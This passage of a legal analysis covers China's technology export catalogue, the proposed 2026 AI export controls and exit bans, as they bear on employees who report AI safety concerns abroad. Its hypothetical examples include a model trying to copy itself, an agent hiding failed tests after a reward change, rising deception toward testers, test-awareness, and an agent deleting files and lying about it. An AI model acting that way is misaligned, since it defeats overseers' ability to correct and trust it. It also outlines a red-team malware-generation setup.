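The lunch in Beijing also looks different under the catalogue, because the technology regulations have no express rule about giving technology to a foreigner inside China. They define an export as moving technology out of the country through trade, investment, or economic and technical cooperation. Being listed in the catalogue does not by itself make a technology subject to the Export Control Law's catch-all, fines or Article 32. Foreign trade and customs legislation sets the penalties for breaching the catalogue.

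The catalogue may soon matter more than the dual-use list for model weights. According to Akin, the AI entries the ministries proposed in October 2026 would go into the catalogue, including one for the weights of very large models.

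## The technology export catalogue and its 2020 algorithm entries

China lets most technology leave the country freely, and the catalogue lists the exceptions. The catalogue's main legal basis is the Foreign Trade Law, whose latest revision took effect in March 2026. Article 18 gives twelve grounds for restricting trade, including national security, human health and the growth of a domestic industry. Wei's side-by-side comparison of the old and new texts in *Foreign Trade Law (Revision)* (2025) shows that the revision also added sovereignty and security to the law's stated aims.

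### Prohibited, restricted and free technologies

The ministries last overhauled the catalogue in December 2023, when they cut it from 164 entries to 134. Of these, 24 were prohibited technologies and 110 were restricted, according to Xinhua's *China revises catalogue of technologies subject to export bans, restrictions* (2023). The entries on recommendation algorithms and AI interfaces are restricted. The prohibited entries have little to do with AI and include the making of Xuan paper for calligraphy, rare earth refining and the encryption of satellite signals.

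Exporters can freely export any technology outside the catalogue unless another law restricts it, but they must register the contract. The authorities have three working days to complete the registration. An exporter who fails to register gets a warning, and one who then refuses to register can be fined up to 50,000 yuan.

Under the Foreign Trade Law, MOFCOM can also, with the State Council's approval, temporarily restrict or ban exports of a technology that is not in the catalogue. Dual-use technology falls under the export control system instead. JETRO, Japan's trade promotion body, concludes that an exporter whose technology appears in both the catalogue and the dual-use list needs only the dual-use licence.

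### How an exporter gets a licence

An exporter of restricted technology needs two approvals, one before negotiating and one after signing a contract. Under the ministries' 2009 licensing measures, provincial commerce and science departments handle both.

The exporter applies to the provincial commerce department, which has 30 working days to decide. Within that period, the science department arranges an expert review. Officials consider whether the export would endanger national security, whether it fits China's trade, industrial and science policies, and whether it would help Chinese exports. If the technology is a state secret, the exporter must pass a secrecy review before applying.

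A successful applicant receives a letter of intent, valid for three years. Without one, no organisation or individual may hold substantive negotiations with a foreign party or make a binding commitment to export the technology. After signing a contract, the exporter submits a copy with a list of the technical materials to be sent, and the department has another 15 working days to grant or refuse the licence. The contract takes effect only when the licence is issued.

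This procedure is as impractical for an employee with a safety concern as the dual-use licensing procedure, and the review criteria do not include whether the export would help prevent harm.

### Whether an unpaid disclosure is a technology export

The State Council's *Administrative Regulations of the People's Republic of China on Technology Import* (2020) define a technology export as a transfer out of China "by way of trade, investment, or economic and technical cooperation". Their examples are assigning or licensing a patent, assigning a patent application, transferring technical secrets, providing technical services, and transferring technology "by other means".

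On a narrow reading of the regulations, an engineer who sends a journalist a file for free has not exported technology, because the engineer is not trading, investing or cooperating on a project. The legal scholar Zhang Naigen wrote in 2013 that transfers under the regulations take the form of a contract. The licensing procedure supports his view, since it requires a contract. The State Council also did not adopt the Export Control Law's wider definition when it revised the regulations in November 2020, a month after that law passed.

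The broad reading relies on the words "by other means". *China Amended its Technology Export Catalogue* (Ren, Huo and colleagues, 2020) applies the regulations to any transfer out of China by an individual or a company, whether "by trade or investment or other methods". This stretches the text, because the "other means" are examples of the transfers defined in the previous sentence of the regulations, so they should still have to take place through trade, investment or cooperation.

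A better argument for the broad reading comes from the Foreign Trade Law, though it does not show that a leak is an export. The law sets a fine for some unlicensed exports that bring no illegal gains, so legislators evidently expected that a person could export technology without making money. But that would also be true of a company that transfers technology to its foreign subsidiary free of charge or sells it at a loss.

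The narrow reading seems right for a one-off disclosure to a journalist, but it is less certain when the recipient is a foreign researcher. Neither the law nor the regulations define "economic and technical cooperation", and an engineer who sends code to a foreign university, answers questions about it and helps run further tests is cooperating in the ordinary sense, even without pay. A single email warning the same university about a dangerous system is much more like a disclosure to a journalist.

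JETRO found that, as of December 2025, China's commerce authorities had published no figures on licence applications and no case in which they had punished someone for exporting without a licence.

### Penalties

Under the technology regulations, a person who exports a prohibited technology, or a restricted one without a licence, can receive a warning, lose any illegal gains and pay a fine of one to five times those gains. If the exporter has a licence but goes beyond its terms, the maximum fine is three times the gains. Officials can instead apply the penalties in the Customs Law.

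Because this formula multiplies illegal gains, the fine for an unpaid disclosure would be zero. The Foreign Trade Law allows a fine of up to 500,000 yuan for exporters with no illegal gains, but only where other laws and regulations "have no provision". An employee could argue that the technology regulations do have one, while officials might argue that those regulations provide no workable fine when there are no gains. The authorities can also bar an offender from technology trade for one to three years, which would matter far more to a company than to an engineer.

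For serious cases, the regulations refer to the crimes of smuggling, illegal business operations and leaking state secrets. None of these fits an employee who gives away unclassified code. The crime of illegal business operations requires some kind of business, and the smuggling offences fit a leak poorly, as they do under the Export Control Law. A prosecutor could probably more easily use Article 219-1 of the Criminal Law, on supplying trade secrets abroad, which does not depend on the catalogue.

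### The revision of 28 August 2020

The AI entries date from August 2020, when the ministries revised the catalogue for the first time since 2008. They had consulted on a draft in 2018, according to the law firm White & Case. The revision changed 53 entries. By Ren and colleagues' count, it deleted four prohibited and five restricted technologies, added 23 restricted technologies, and reworded 21 existing entries.

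The 23 additions included drones, lasers and "information countermeasure technology". The last of these could matter to staff who build tools for testing a model's hacking skills. The ministries added the recommendation and AI interface wording to an older entry on information processing, so it is not one of the 23. They also added speech synthesis, automatic scoring of spoken language and automatic marking of exams to that entry.

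The 2020 wording is no longer in force, because the December 2023 announcement replaced it. Han Kun sets out the Chinese text of both versions, which translates roughly as follows:

| Subject | Wording of 2020 | Wording since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Personalised information push service technology based on data analysis | The same words, followed by examples: learning users' preferences through continuous training on massive data, sensing those preferences in real time, modelling the features of content, matching content to preferences, and large-scale distributed real-time computing to support recommendation algorithms |
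| AI interfaces | AI interactive interface technology, including speech recognition, microphone arrays, voice wake-up and interactive understanding | AI interactive interface technology specifically for Chinese and minority languages |

The change to the AI interface entry matters most to chatbot developers. Under the 2020 wording, officials could have argued that a language model counted as "interactive understanding". Since 2023, the entry has covered only technology specifically for Chinese or a minority language. A voice assistant built for Tibetan speakers would still be covered, but a general model that answers in dozens of languages probably would not. The July 2025 revision dealt with batteries, metals and building, and did not change the AI wording.

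The recommendation entry became more detailed but not clearly narrower. Han Kun points out that the examples are stages of one recommendation system, and that the list is open-ended. The firm also takes "massive data" as a sign that regulators are mainly concerned with algorithms trained on large numbers of users. Neither the catalogue nor related rules define how much data is "massive".

### Techniques, parameters and descriptions

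Each entry names a technology and lists one or more "control points". CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) translates their definition as the "technical content, characteristics, and scope" of the technology to be controlled. The recommendation entry therefore covers methods for learning what users like and choosing content for them. The definition does not mention documents, data or descriptions.

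Sending documents abroad can still export a restricted technique. The second licence application must list the papers, data and drawings that the exporter will send, so officials expect technology to be exported in that form. Source code for ranking videos would count, as would a design document detailed enough for another company to build the same system.

It is less clear whether the catalogue controls a recommendation system's trained parameters. The catalogue often uses figures as thresholds for control. For example, it restricts technology for translating Chinese into foreign languages only if the system scores above 4.5 out of 5. Setting such a threshold is different from controlling the numbers inside a system. MOFCOM's October 2025 announcement on rare earths, made under the Export Control Law and suspended the following month, explicitly defined technology to include process parameters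 and simulation data. The recommendation entry has no similar clause.

But the entry does mention "continuous training on massive data", which produces the parameters, and a competitor with both the parameters and the code could run the system at once. It would be safer to treat the parameters as part of the restricted technology.

A general description is different because the regulations control the transfer of technology, and a person who learns that an app recommends videos according to viewing time has not acquired the means to build one. The CAC's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms even require providers to publish the basic principles, purposes and main operating mechanisms of their services. ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, went further that year when its engineers published a paper on Monolith, a real-time recommendation system. If every description were restricted,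 much of this published material would need a licence before it reached foreign readers.

One practical way to judge whether a disclosure transfers a technique is to ask whether the recipient could use the information to reproduce or improve it. The catalogue does not state this test, but it follows from the idea of a transfer. Under this test, sharing a ranking formula would count as a transfer, but describing the formula's effects on people would not.

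### TikTok

The sale of TikTok's American business has been the main public test of these entries. President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell the business in August 2020. The ministries published the revised catalogue two weeks later, while ByteDance was negotiating with American buyers.

The next day, Xinhua quoted Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, as saying that the recommendation and AI interface wording might apply to ByteDance. According to press reports, he advised the company to consider pausing its talks. CSET's *Revisions to the Content of the Catalog of Prohibited or Restricted Technology* (2020) suggests that quoting an academic allowed Beijing to signal opposition to the sale without committing itself. MOFCOM said the revision was routine and did not target any specific company (Zhong, *No bias in tech export curbs*, 2020). The 2018 consultation gives this denial some support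 but does not explain the timing of the revision's publication.

ByteDance then proposed a partnership with the American companies Oracle and Walmart. It said the plan would not transfer any algorithms, though Oracle could inspect the American app's source code. ByteDance still applied to Beijing's commerce bureau for a technology export licence that September. American courts blocked Trump's attempt to ban the app, the partnership lapsed, and Chinese authorities never announced a decision on the application.

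In March 2023, MOFCOM said that selling TikTok would involve exporting technology and would need a licence. In April 2024, Congress passed a law requiring ByteDance to give up control of TikTok's American business or have the app banned. ByteDance told an American court that the Chinese government would not allow it to sell the recommendation engine. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, but Trump repeatedly delayed its enforcement after returning to office.

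American and Chinese negotiators reached a framework agreement on TikTok in Madrid in September 2025. A deputy head of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) said that it included licensing the algorithm, and that China would review the technology export according to law. The deal closed on 22 January 2026. A new joint venture took over data security, content moderation and the algorithm for the American app. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX each hold 15 per cent of the venture, and ByteDance kept 19.9 per cent.

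According to press accounts of the deal, ByteDance licensed the algorithm rather than selling it. The joint venture said it would retrain the algorithm on American users' data and keep it in Oracle's American cloud. The arrangement still looks like a technology export, because the regulations cover licensing as well as sales. The authorities do not publish their decisions on export licences, so outsiders cannot tell whether ByteDance received one under the catalogue or on what terms.

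The TikTok case supports reading the recommendation entry as mainly a control on commercial deals. Both governments cared about who could own, run and modify a working system. In those years, American researchers, journalists and politicians described what TikTok's recommendations did to users, and China publicly objected to the sale rather than to these descriptions. But none of these critics was a Chinese engineer with inside knowledge, so the case does not settle how officials would treat one who made similar statements.

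The timing of the 2020 revision also shows that relying on a gap in the catalogue is risky. ByteDance began its negotiations when the catalogue had no entry on recommendation algorithms, but had to consider applying for a licence before the talks ended. Ren and colleagues advised companies that had signed contracts but not yet sent the technology to stop and apply for a licence.

### Describing harm caused by a recommender

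Suppose an engineer at a Chinese short-video company discovers that its foreign app shows teenagers more and more videos about self-harm after they watch a few sad clips. Managers have seen the results and decided not to change the system. The engineer wants to tell a foreign newspaper.

The engineer could write, "Our recommender pushes self-harm videos to vulnerable teenagers, and managers know." That sentence does not disclose restricted technology. It describes an effect that an outsider could find by creating test accounts, and it would not help a competitor build a recommender. Adding the number of teenagers affected would make the warning more useful without revealing how the recommender works.

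Explaining the cause is harder. "The system gives too much weight to viewing time" is a general statement about a well-known technique. Saying that the company multiplies one signal by 3.2 and another by 0.4, and updates both every few seconds, begins to reveal how the system works. Two numbers would hardly be enough to copy it, but a full table of signals and weights could save a competitor months of experiments. The engineer could usually leave out the table and say that managers tested a safer setting and rejected it.

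The ranking code and trained parameters are restricted technology on almost any reading of the entry. But sending them to the newspaper would breach the catalogue's rules only if the disclosure counted as an export, and under the narrow reading it does not. The engineer would take a much greater risk by giving them to a foreign university that had agreed to analyse the system with the engineer's help, because that arrangement resembles technical cooperation.

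The current entries pose less risk to staff who work on general language models. A report that a chatbot encourages users' delusions, or even transcripts that prove it, would reveal little about how to match content to a user's preferences. The catalogue does not yet list the weights of such models, though the October 2026 proposals may change that.

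## Proposed export controls on large models and AI agents

On 16 October 2026, MOFCOM and the science ministry published Announcement No. 48, which proposes 40 additions to the technology export catalogue. Twelve concern solar power, five biomedicine and 23 AI. Of the AI entries, six would ban exports and 17 would require a licence. Under the draft, the weights of a leading Chinese chatbot could become a restricted technology.

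The ministries took comments until 15 November. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December, still describes the changes as proposed, so no final version seems to have appeared by then. The new bans and licensing duties are therefore not yet in force. However, the announcement also requires exporters to register exports of the listed technologies, and that duty took effect on the day of publication.

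### What the ministries want to prevent

The draft followed several months of talks with industry. In July 2026, 世界新聞網's *中國擬限制海外取得尖端AI模型 防關鍵技術外流* relayed a Reuters report that MOFCOM had met Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and other companies to discuss limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. According to Reuters' unnamed sources, participants also considered making it an offence under national security law to leak or steal core AI technology.

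The October draft is milder. It lets foreigners keep using Chinese models through apps and online services, and MOFCOM's explanation of it mentions no new offence of leaking. Such an offence would matter more to employees than anything in the catalogue, because prosecutors might not have to prove that an export took place.

MOFCOM gives safety as one reason for the proposed controls. Its spokesperson said that criminals or hostile groups could use some of the listed technologies to attack critical infrastructure, and that the controls should keep AI under human control. An employee who warns that a model might escape control has much the same aim, but none of the exceptions MOFCOM described is for safety warnings.

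ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) sorts the AI entries by whether they mainly protect intellectual property or state security, and puts large models in the intellectual property group. If that is right, officials enforcing the large-model entry should care most about whether a foreign competitor gains know-how. A report that a model behaves dangerously gives a competitor very little know-how.

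### The 23 AI entries

Akin summarises the entries in English. The table groups them by subject.

| Subject | Exports the draft would ban | Exports that would need a licence |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | Models offered as a service after training on core data | Models offered as a service after training on important data; core technology of models that pass a compute, size or ranking test |
| AI agents | High-performance agents for highly sensitive settings, such as critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems | Technology for task planning, cooperation between agents, tool use and strategic decisions, above set thresholds |
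| Cyber security | AI-driven technology for generating malicious code, evading defences and varying code to avoid detection, if it meets set thresholds and could attack those same sensitive systems | AI-assisted vulnerability discovery that meets set benchmarks |
| Synthetic media | Certain systems for checking whether media is authentic, with at least 95% accuracy and recall | Detection systems with at least 98% accuracy and recall; high-performance methods of hiding data in images and video |
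| Speech and language | None | Voiceprint recognition, and translation of Chinese and minority languages, above set thresholds |
| Chips and clusters | None | Some designs for AI and memory chips; technology for running clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips |

The malicious-code entry could affect safety teams because they sometimes build the kind of system it describes. To find out whether a model can help attackers, a team might write a program that makes the model produce malware, tests the malware against antivirus software and has the model revise it whenever the software detects it. That program might meet the thresholds for a ban, but the team's finding that the model evaded detection in 40 of 100 attempts would not, because a success rate does not enable anyone to generate malware.

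It is less clear whether the controls cover the malware that the test produces. MOFCOM says the controls exclude products made with the listed technologies, so an engineer could argue that a malicious file is such a product rather than the technology itself. But a file that rewrites its own code to avoid detection might contain the controlled technique, and the 2021 vulnerability rules restrict attack tools either way.

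A bad test result might also suggest that the model itself belongs in the banned class. The entry describes technology for generating and varying malicious code, which suggests that it covers purpose-built systems rather than chatbots that can also write malware. But an official who wanted to stop the export of a general model could cite the developer's own tests as evidence that it met the thresholds.

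The draft treats vulnerability discovery more leniently, probably because defenders need it too. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal notes in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) that this technology can be used for both defence and attack, and that the draft would license it rather than ban it.

An agent's intended use can determine whether its export is banned. The ban covers agents "specially or mainly" for sensitive settings, according to 聯合新聞網's *陸收緊AI大模型技術出口 反擊美國封鎖人工智慧晶片*. A general coding agent that a power company happens to use should therefore fall outside the ban, but an agent designed to operate the power grid might not. Under the licensing entries, whether an agent needs a licence depends on how deep a chain of tasks it can carry out, how often it succeeds and how well it operates other systems. Jincheng Tongda & Neal point out that having agent functions does not by itself mean a product needs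 a licence.

### The compute, size and ranking tests

The entry on large-model core technology applies if a model took at least 10^26 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or has reached a "global leading" level of capability.

No Chinese model released by 20 October 2026 is thought to have crossed the compute threshold of 10^26 operations. ChinaTalk, using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, puts the largest Chinese training runs at roughly 2 x 10^25, a fifth of that. The same figure appeared in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and is in California's AI safety law, SB 53.

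Four Chinese models released since mid-2024 meet the size threshold: Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0, Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. DeepSeek and Z.ai have models near or above one trillion parameters, and ChinaTalk expects their next releases to meet it. Alibaba plans models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

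The compute and size tests give such different results because many Chinese developers use a design called mixture of experts. Such a model uses only a few of its many sub-networks for each token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. The parameters it uses for a given token are its active parameters. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, two to calculate the model's output and four to work out how to adjust the parameters.

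Take a model with 60 billion active parameters and 40 trillion tokens of training text:

6 x (60 x 10^9) x (40 x 10^12) = 1.44 x 10^25 operations

That is about a seventh of the compute threshold. To reach the threshold, the developer would need to train the same model on about 280 trillion tokens. But if the model has 2.1 trillion parameters in total, it meets the size test, and its core technology would need an export licence. If it used all 2.1 trillion parameters for every token, training would take about 5 x 10^26 operations, five times the compute threshold.

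A developer can avoid the size test more easily than the compute test, since it could build the same model with 1.9 trillion parameters and lose little. The ranking test might still apply. It covers models in the global top ten in public evaluations by mainstream Chinese or foreign testing organisations or by large industrial platforms. According to ChinaTalk, the ranking criteria include overall performance, specialised abilities, the number of user calls to the model, training efficiency and safety.

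The draft does not specify a ranking body, and rankings often differ. A model could qualify because many people use it, even if it is small and cheap, or because it scores well on safety. Akin says the rank at the time of export counts, so a model could need a licence one month and not the next.

This makes the test hard for an engineer to apply to a released model. An unreleased model that no outside organisation has evaluated has no public rank, so its core technology should need a licence only if the model meets the compute or size test, or if another entry covers the technology.

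### What counts as core technology

Under the draft, core technology includes a model's finished weights, key checkpoints (copies of the model saved at particular points in training), underlying source code, architecture design, and methods for improving training or making a finished model run faster. An engineer could therefore transfer core technology without sending any weights, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn companies to check whether they are sending any of these items abroad separately.

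The firm's list does not include test scores or incident records. A test report can still contain core technology, for instance if an appendix reproduces the training code to explain why the model failed. An engineer could argue from the word "underlying" that a short script for counting failed tests is not core technology, but that argument would be hard to make for the code that trained the model.

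### Whether important data is a separate condition

The Straits Times describes the draft differently. It reports that the licensing requirement covers core technology for models that were trained on important data and also have either at least 2 trillion parameters or a top-ten rank. If that were right, a developer would not need a license to export a very large model trained only on public web pages.

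The more detailed accounts of the annex's control points treat important data as a separate condition. ChinaTalk applies the compute, size and ranking tests without mentioning training data. Akin lists models trained on important data and the core technology of large models as two kinds of restricted technology, but in the same bullet point, so a reader could mistake them for one kind.

Jincheng Tongda & Neal gives the clearest reason to treat the important-data and core-technology conditions as separate. The firm says a model can qualify for an exclusion from the first and still fall under the second, which could not happen if both required the use of important data. On this evidence, the 2.1-trillion-parameter model would need an export licence even if its developer had used no important data, and a far smaller model could need one because of its data alone.

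One exclusion covers important data that anyone can lawfully obtain from public sources. The other applies if important data make up no more than 0.1% of the training data, which would be up to 40 billion tokens out of 40 trillion if officials measure the share in tokens. The developer must also take necessary security measures, the important data must not substantially improve the model's ability to help develop core technologies in the field concerned, and the model must not reproduce the important data in its answers.

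Because of the last condition, the results of some safety tests can affect whether a developer needs a licence. If a tester gets a model to recite passages from a protected dataset on water supply systems, for example, that is evidence that the developer cannot use the 0.1% exclusion. The exclusions do not apply to models trained on core data, whose export the draft would ban.

Both data conditions refer to models that provide services after training on the data. Read literally, they would exclude a model the company has not yet offered to anyone. Relying on that reading would be unwise, because the state has an interest in protecting the data whether or not the company has customers.

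### Technology already in the public domain

The draft excludes AI technology that is already in the public domain through open-source release, academic papers or similar means. According to Akin, this exclusion applies to every AI entry, including the proposed bans. An engineer could therefore send published weights to a foreign researcher without exporting a listed technology.

The exclusion covers only what the company has published. Chinese developers that release their weights usually keep their training data and training code private, as ChinaTalk notes. An engineer who sends the training code for an open model would still be sending core technology if the model passes one of the tests.

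An employee could hardly use the exclusion to leak unpublished weights, because the weights are not yet public when the employee posts them. Someone who shares the leaked file a week later has a better argument, because the exclusion lists papers and open-source releases only as examples. But in both examples developers deliberately publish their own work, so officials might say a leak does not count.

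A company that releases the weights of a covered model for the first time would need a licence, but MOFCOM promises "automatic licensing" for open-source releases, which it says will basically allow companies to export as soon as they file. ChinaTalk says developers have an incentive to rush out large models before the rules become final. If a company cut its safety tests short to do so, its employees might have a new concern to report.

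### Online services and joint research

MOFCOM mainly considers whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. A foreign customer who uses a model through an app, a website or an API (a connection that lets one program use another) receives answers but not the weights, so MOFCOM leaves these services outside the large-model controls. Installing a restricted model on a server abroad is an export even if the Chinese company owns the server, though automatic licensing may be available in that case.

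MOFCOM also excludes lightweight models that run on a user's own device, but Jincheng Tongda & Neal caution that its answers do not define "lightweight" in detail. The definition matters to manufacturers because a model inside an exported robot may need regular updates. Mondaq's *AI出海与出口管制* (2026), written before the draft appeared, describes considerable dispute over whether each update is a new export.

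The exclusion for online services means foreign safety researchers can query a Chinese model through its public API, record what it does and publish the results without receiving restricted technology. An employee who suggests that they test whether the model deceives its users gives them no core technology. If the employee also sends a working jailbreak, the vulnerability rules may apply.

The same reasoning applies to transcripts. Every API customer receives a model's answers, and MOFCOM does not treat that as exporting the model, so twenty transcripts showing dangerous behaviour should not count as core technology merely because the model generated them. Officials might still argue that a large collection of answers passes on some of the model's abilities, since developers can train a smaller model on a larger model's answers, a technique called distillation.

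An employee might also give a foreign tester a login for an unreleased model. The weights would stay in China, which fits MOFCOM's reasoning, but its answer concerns services that companies offer to customers. Sharing an internal login without permission would clearly breach the employer's rules and perhaps be a crime, whether or not the catalogue restricts it.

Automatic licensing would also cover work on international standards and joint research that uses foreign resources. A Chinese developer and a foreign safety institute could plausibly use it to test a restricted model together, although MOFCOM does not mention safety testing. The developer would have to want the project and apply for the licence. MOFCOM offers automatic licensing only for restricted technologies, so it would not help with agents or malicious-code systems in the banned class.

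### The registration duty already in force

Since 16 October, exporters have had to register online with MOFCOM before exporting any of the 40 technologies. They must decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list, and must also register exports that were already under way. According to 經濟通's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026), the registration covers basic information about the exporter and recipient, the destination, the technology and its use, and the export's expected value.

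Registration is not a licence, as Jincheng Tongda & Neal stress, and listing a technology in the draft does not yet restrict its export. MOFCOM says it wants to learn how much demand there is for such exports and to guard against risks. The duty lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect and applies in four situations:

- someone transfers ownership of the technology to a party abroad;
- someone authorises a party abroad to use technology located in China, for example by licensing model weights;
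- the owner or actual controller of technology in China changes to a foreign entity;
- MOFCOM issues a notice or similar document that expressly requires registration.

None of these triggers fits an ordinary leak. If an engineer sends unreleased weights to a newspaper, the company still owns them, and the leak does not change who controls the company's technology. ChinaTalk links the change-of-control trigger to Manus, a Chinese agent start-up that moved to Singapore and agreed in December 2025 to sell itself to Meta. A Chinese security review then led to the reversal of the deal.

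Authorising foreign use comes closest to describing a leak, especially if the engineer sends the weights to a safety institute and asks it to test them. The institute would then be using Chinese technology at a Chinese citizen's invitation. But it would be strange to call a leak that the owner forbids an authorisation, since an engineer normally has no power to license the employer's model and the published examples concern people who have such rights.

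However, the registration form includes a request for exporters to describe any export they make without a contract. ChinaTalk suggests that this may refer to open-source releases and to code shared within a corporate group. Even so, the request weakens the argument that a technology export always requires a contract, which is part of the case for treating unpaid disclosures as outside the catalogue. It suggests that officials are thinking about transfers other than sales, though it does not make an employee an exporter.

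MOFCOM can also add triggers to the list. Akin considers it unsettled which activities companies must register. Before the final catalogue appears, MOFCOM could issue a notice that covers any sharing of model weights with foreigners, which would make an employee's position much worse.

For now, the duty to register may help employees more than it endangers them. If a company licenses a covered model to a foreign customer without registering, an employee who knows about it has evidence of a breach to report, even if no rule required the company to test the model for catastrophic risks. MOFCOM's published answers mention no penalty for failing to register, so it is unclear how seriously officials would treat such a report.

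### Findings that reveal technology and findings that report behaviour

National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) notes that the draft separates underlying capabilities, such as model weights, from the products and services that companies build on them. Similarly, some safety findings give the recipient part of the technology, while others only describe what a system did or how its developer responded.

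The distinction matters only for the catalogue, because a report about behaviour can still be a trade secret or intelligence. The distinction also does not settle whether an unpaid disclosure is an export. The draft would probably affect common kinds of material as follows.

| Material | What it gives the recipient | Likely position under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| A statement that the model tried to copy itself in 12 of 50 tests | Behaviour | Not core technology |
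| Scores and a general account of the test method | Behaviour | Not core technology |
| Emails in which managers agree to skip a test | The company's conduct | Not core technology, unless technical files are attached |
| Transcripts and agent logs | Mostly behaviour | Usually not core technology, but they may contain code or detailed designs |
| An explanation of how training caused the problem | Depends on the detail | Uncertain |
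| Software for automated attacks on a model or network | A working tool | May fall under the cyber security or agent entries |
| Weights, key checkpoints or training code | The technology itself | Core technology if the model passes one of the tests |

Explanations of causes are the most difficult to handle, because they are often what makes a warning useful. For example, an engineer might report that a coding agent began to hide its failed tests after the company changed the training rewards. This identifies a cause that outside researchers would recognise, without explaining how to build the agent. But the formula for the new rewards, including the weight the company gives to each goal, might help a competitor train a better agent, so it looks like a training method.

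As with the recommender's table of signals and weights, the engineer could leave out the formula and say, "The new rewards gave the agent credit for reporting success, whether or not the report was true."

Checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training, raise a similar problem. A researcher can compare them to show when the model began to deceive its testers. If the model is large enough, the checkpoints would be core technology, but a graph showing deception rising from 2% to 30% of answers over the last month of training would not, because its dates and scores describe only the model's behaviour.

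Safety researchers who study a model's internal calculations rather than its answers might find a pattern of activity that appears whenever the model seems to detect that it is being tested. Reporting that the pattern exists is close to reporting behaviour, though the pattern is inside the model. The pattern's exact values are of little use without the weights, but the accompanying layer-by-layer measurements could reveal parts of an unpublished architecture. An engineer would have good reason to treat those measurements as core technology and describe the pattern in words.

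An agent's log may show that it deleted a customer's files and then lied about it, which is plainly behaviour. But the log may also contain the full instructions for how several agents divide up a task and check one another's work. Those instructions could fall under the entry on cooperation between agents if the system meets that entry's thresholds, even if the underlying model is too small for the large-model entry. The engineer could remove the instructions and keep the commands that deleted the files, since the warning depends on those commands.

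## Travel approval and exit bans for AI staff

Leading staff at private Chinese AI developers reportedly need permission to go abroad, and since September 2026 the government has had an explicit power to stop citizens from leaving the country over technology export violations. Both controls make it harder for staff to meet foreign researchers or to move abroad before raising a concern, though neither forbids them to speak. An exit ban also lets the authorities penalise someone without a trial.

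### Approval for leading AI staff

In 2025, according to the Wall Street Journal, Chinese authorities told top AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, but did not ban such trips outright. Some engineers at private companies already had to report their travel plans, though they did not necessarily need permission.

By May 2026, government agencies had begun to require approval for foreign trips by some people in advanced AI work at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, according to *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times based on unnamed sources. The agencies had already notified some startup founders, researchers and executives. The industry ministry, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not respond to Bloomberg's requests for comment.

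In September 2026, unnamed sources told Bloomberg that China had extended its travel curbs to some families. The spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives now need Beijing's approval even for short trips, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). An affected founder would find it much harder to move the family abroad before speaking.

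It is unclear how many people need approval, how senior they are, which jobs they do, or whether all of them need it for family travel. Bloomberg's sources said that officials choose people for their importance to the country, not just for their rank or employer, and plan to add more names to the list. A junior tester who knows an unreleased model's weaknesses could therefore be on the list, although the agencies seem to notify the people on it.

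Neither report names a legal basis for the requirement. The State Secrets Law requires classified staff to get approval, and the authorities may have given some AI staff that status, but Bloomberg's sources did not say so. The law sets criteria for refusing classified staff permission to travel and gives them a claim to compensation, whereas someone on an unpublished list may have neither, and no obvious way to challenge a refusal. If officials refused a trip soon after an engineer had complained about a model, the engineer could hardly prove that the two were connected.

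Staff at state laboratories and universities may not hold their own passports, which would prevent most foreign travel even without an exit ban. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2026) reports that the authorities increasingly make government employees, including some at universities, hand over their passports and ask for permission to get them back. Officials say this prevents corruption and deters leaks of state secrets.

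The consequences of travelling without approval are uncertain for private-sector staff. Song and Guan (2026), lawyers at Han Kun, explain that a public official who does so has normally committed a breach of internal discipline. Border officers can enforce an exit ban only after a competent authority has formally imposed it and notified the officers. If the same is true of private AI staff, an engineer who still had a passport could leave without approval but might face trouble on returning. Approval does not guarantee departure, because another authority can still impose a ban.

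### The new grounds for an exit ban

The State Council's Order No. 841 took effect on 15 September 2026. It adds detail to the Exit and Entry Administration Law of 2012, which already let central government departments stop a citizen whose departure might endanger national security or interests. Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) gives the Chinese text of the order's first seven articles beside an English translation. Article 4 contains three grounds for a ban, shown here with the older one:

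| Ground | Who decides | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative detention for obtaining travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally | Immigration authorities | Six months to three years after the penalty ends |
| Unlawful or criminal activity abroad that endangers national security and interests | A State Council department, or the government of the person's home province after an embassy or similar body has verified the facts | Six months to three years after the person returns to China |
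| Breach of export control, technology import and export or similar rules that may endanger industrial or technological security | The commerce ministry or another relevant State Council department | No fixed term |
| Departure that may endanger national security or interests (2012 law) | A State Council department | No fixed term |

The third ground matters most to AI staff. In an official explanation carried by Zhitongcaijing (2026), the government says it wanted the order to deal with people who leave China and then illegally transfer technology. The order's wording is broader and also covers a citizen who emails a file abroad without leaving the country.

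A department using this ground must identify both a breach of the rules and a possible danger to industrial or technological security. It need not show actual harm, because the wording is "may endanger". Article 4 also does not require a court or regulator to have punished the breach first, whereas the ground for border offences applies only to someone who has already received administrative detention.

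A breach is harder to establish for most safety findings. An engineer who tells a foreign institute that a model tried to copy itself has probably not exported a controlled item or a listed technology, so this ground should not apply. Sending unpublished weights could be a breach if the export control catch-all covers them, or if the final technology export catalogue restricts them and the transfer counts as an export. Such a transfer would also fit fairly well with the idea of a danger to industrial or technological security.

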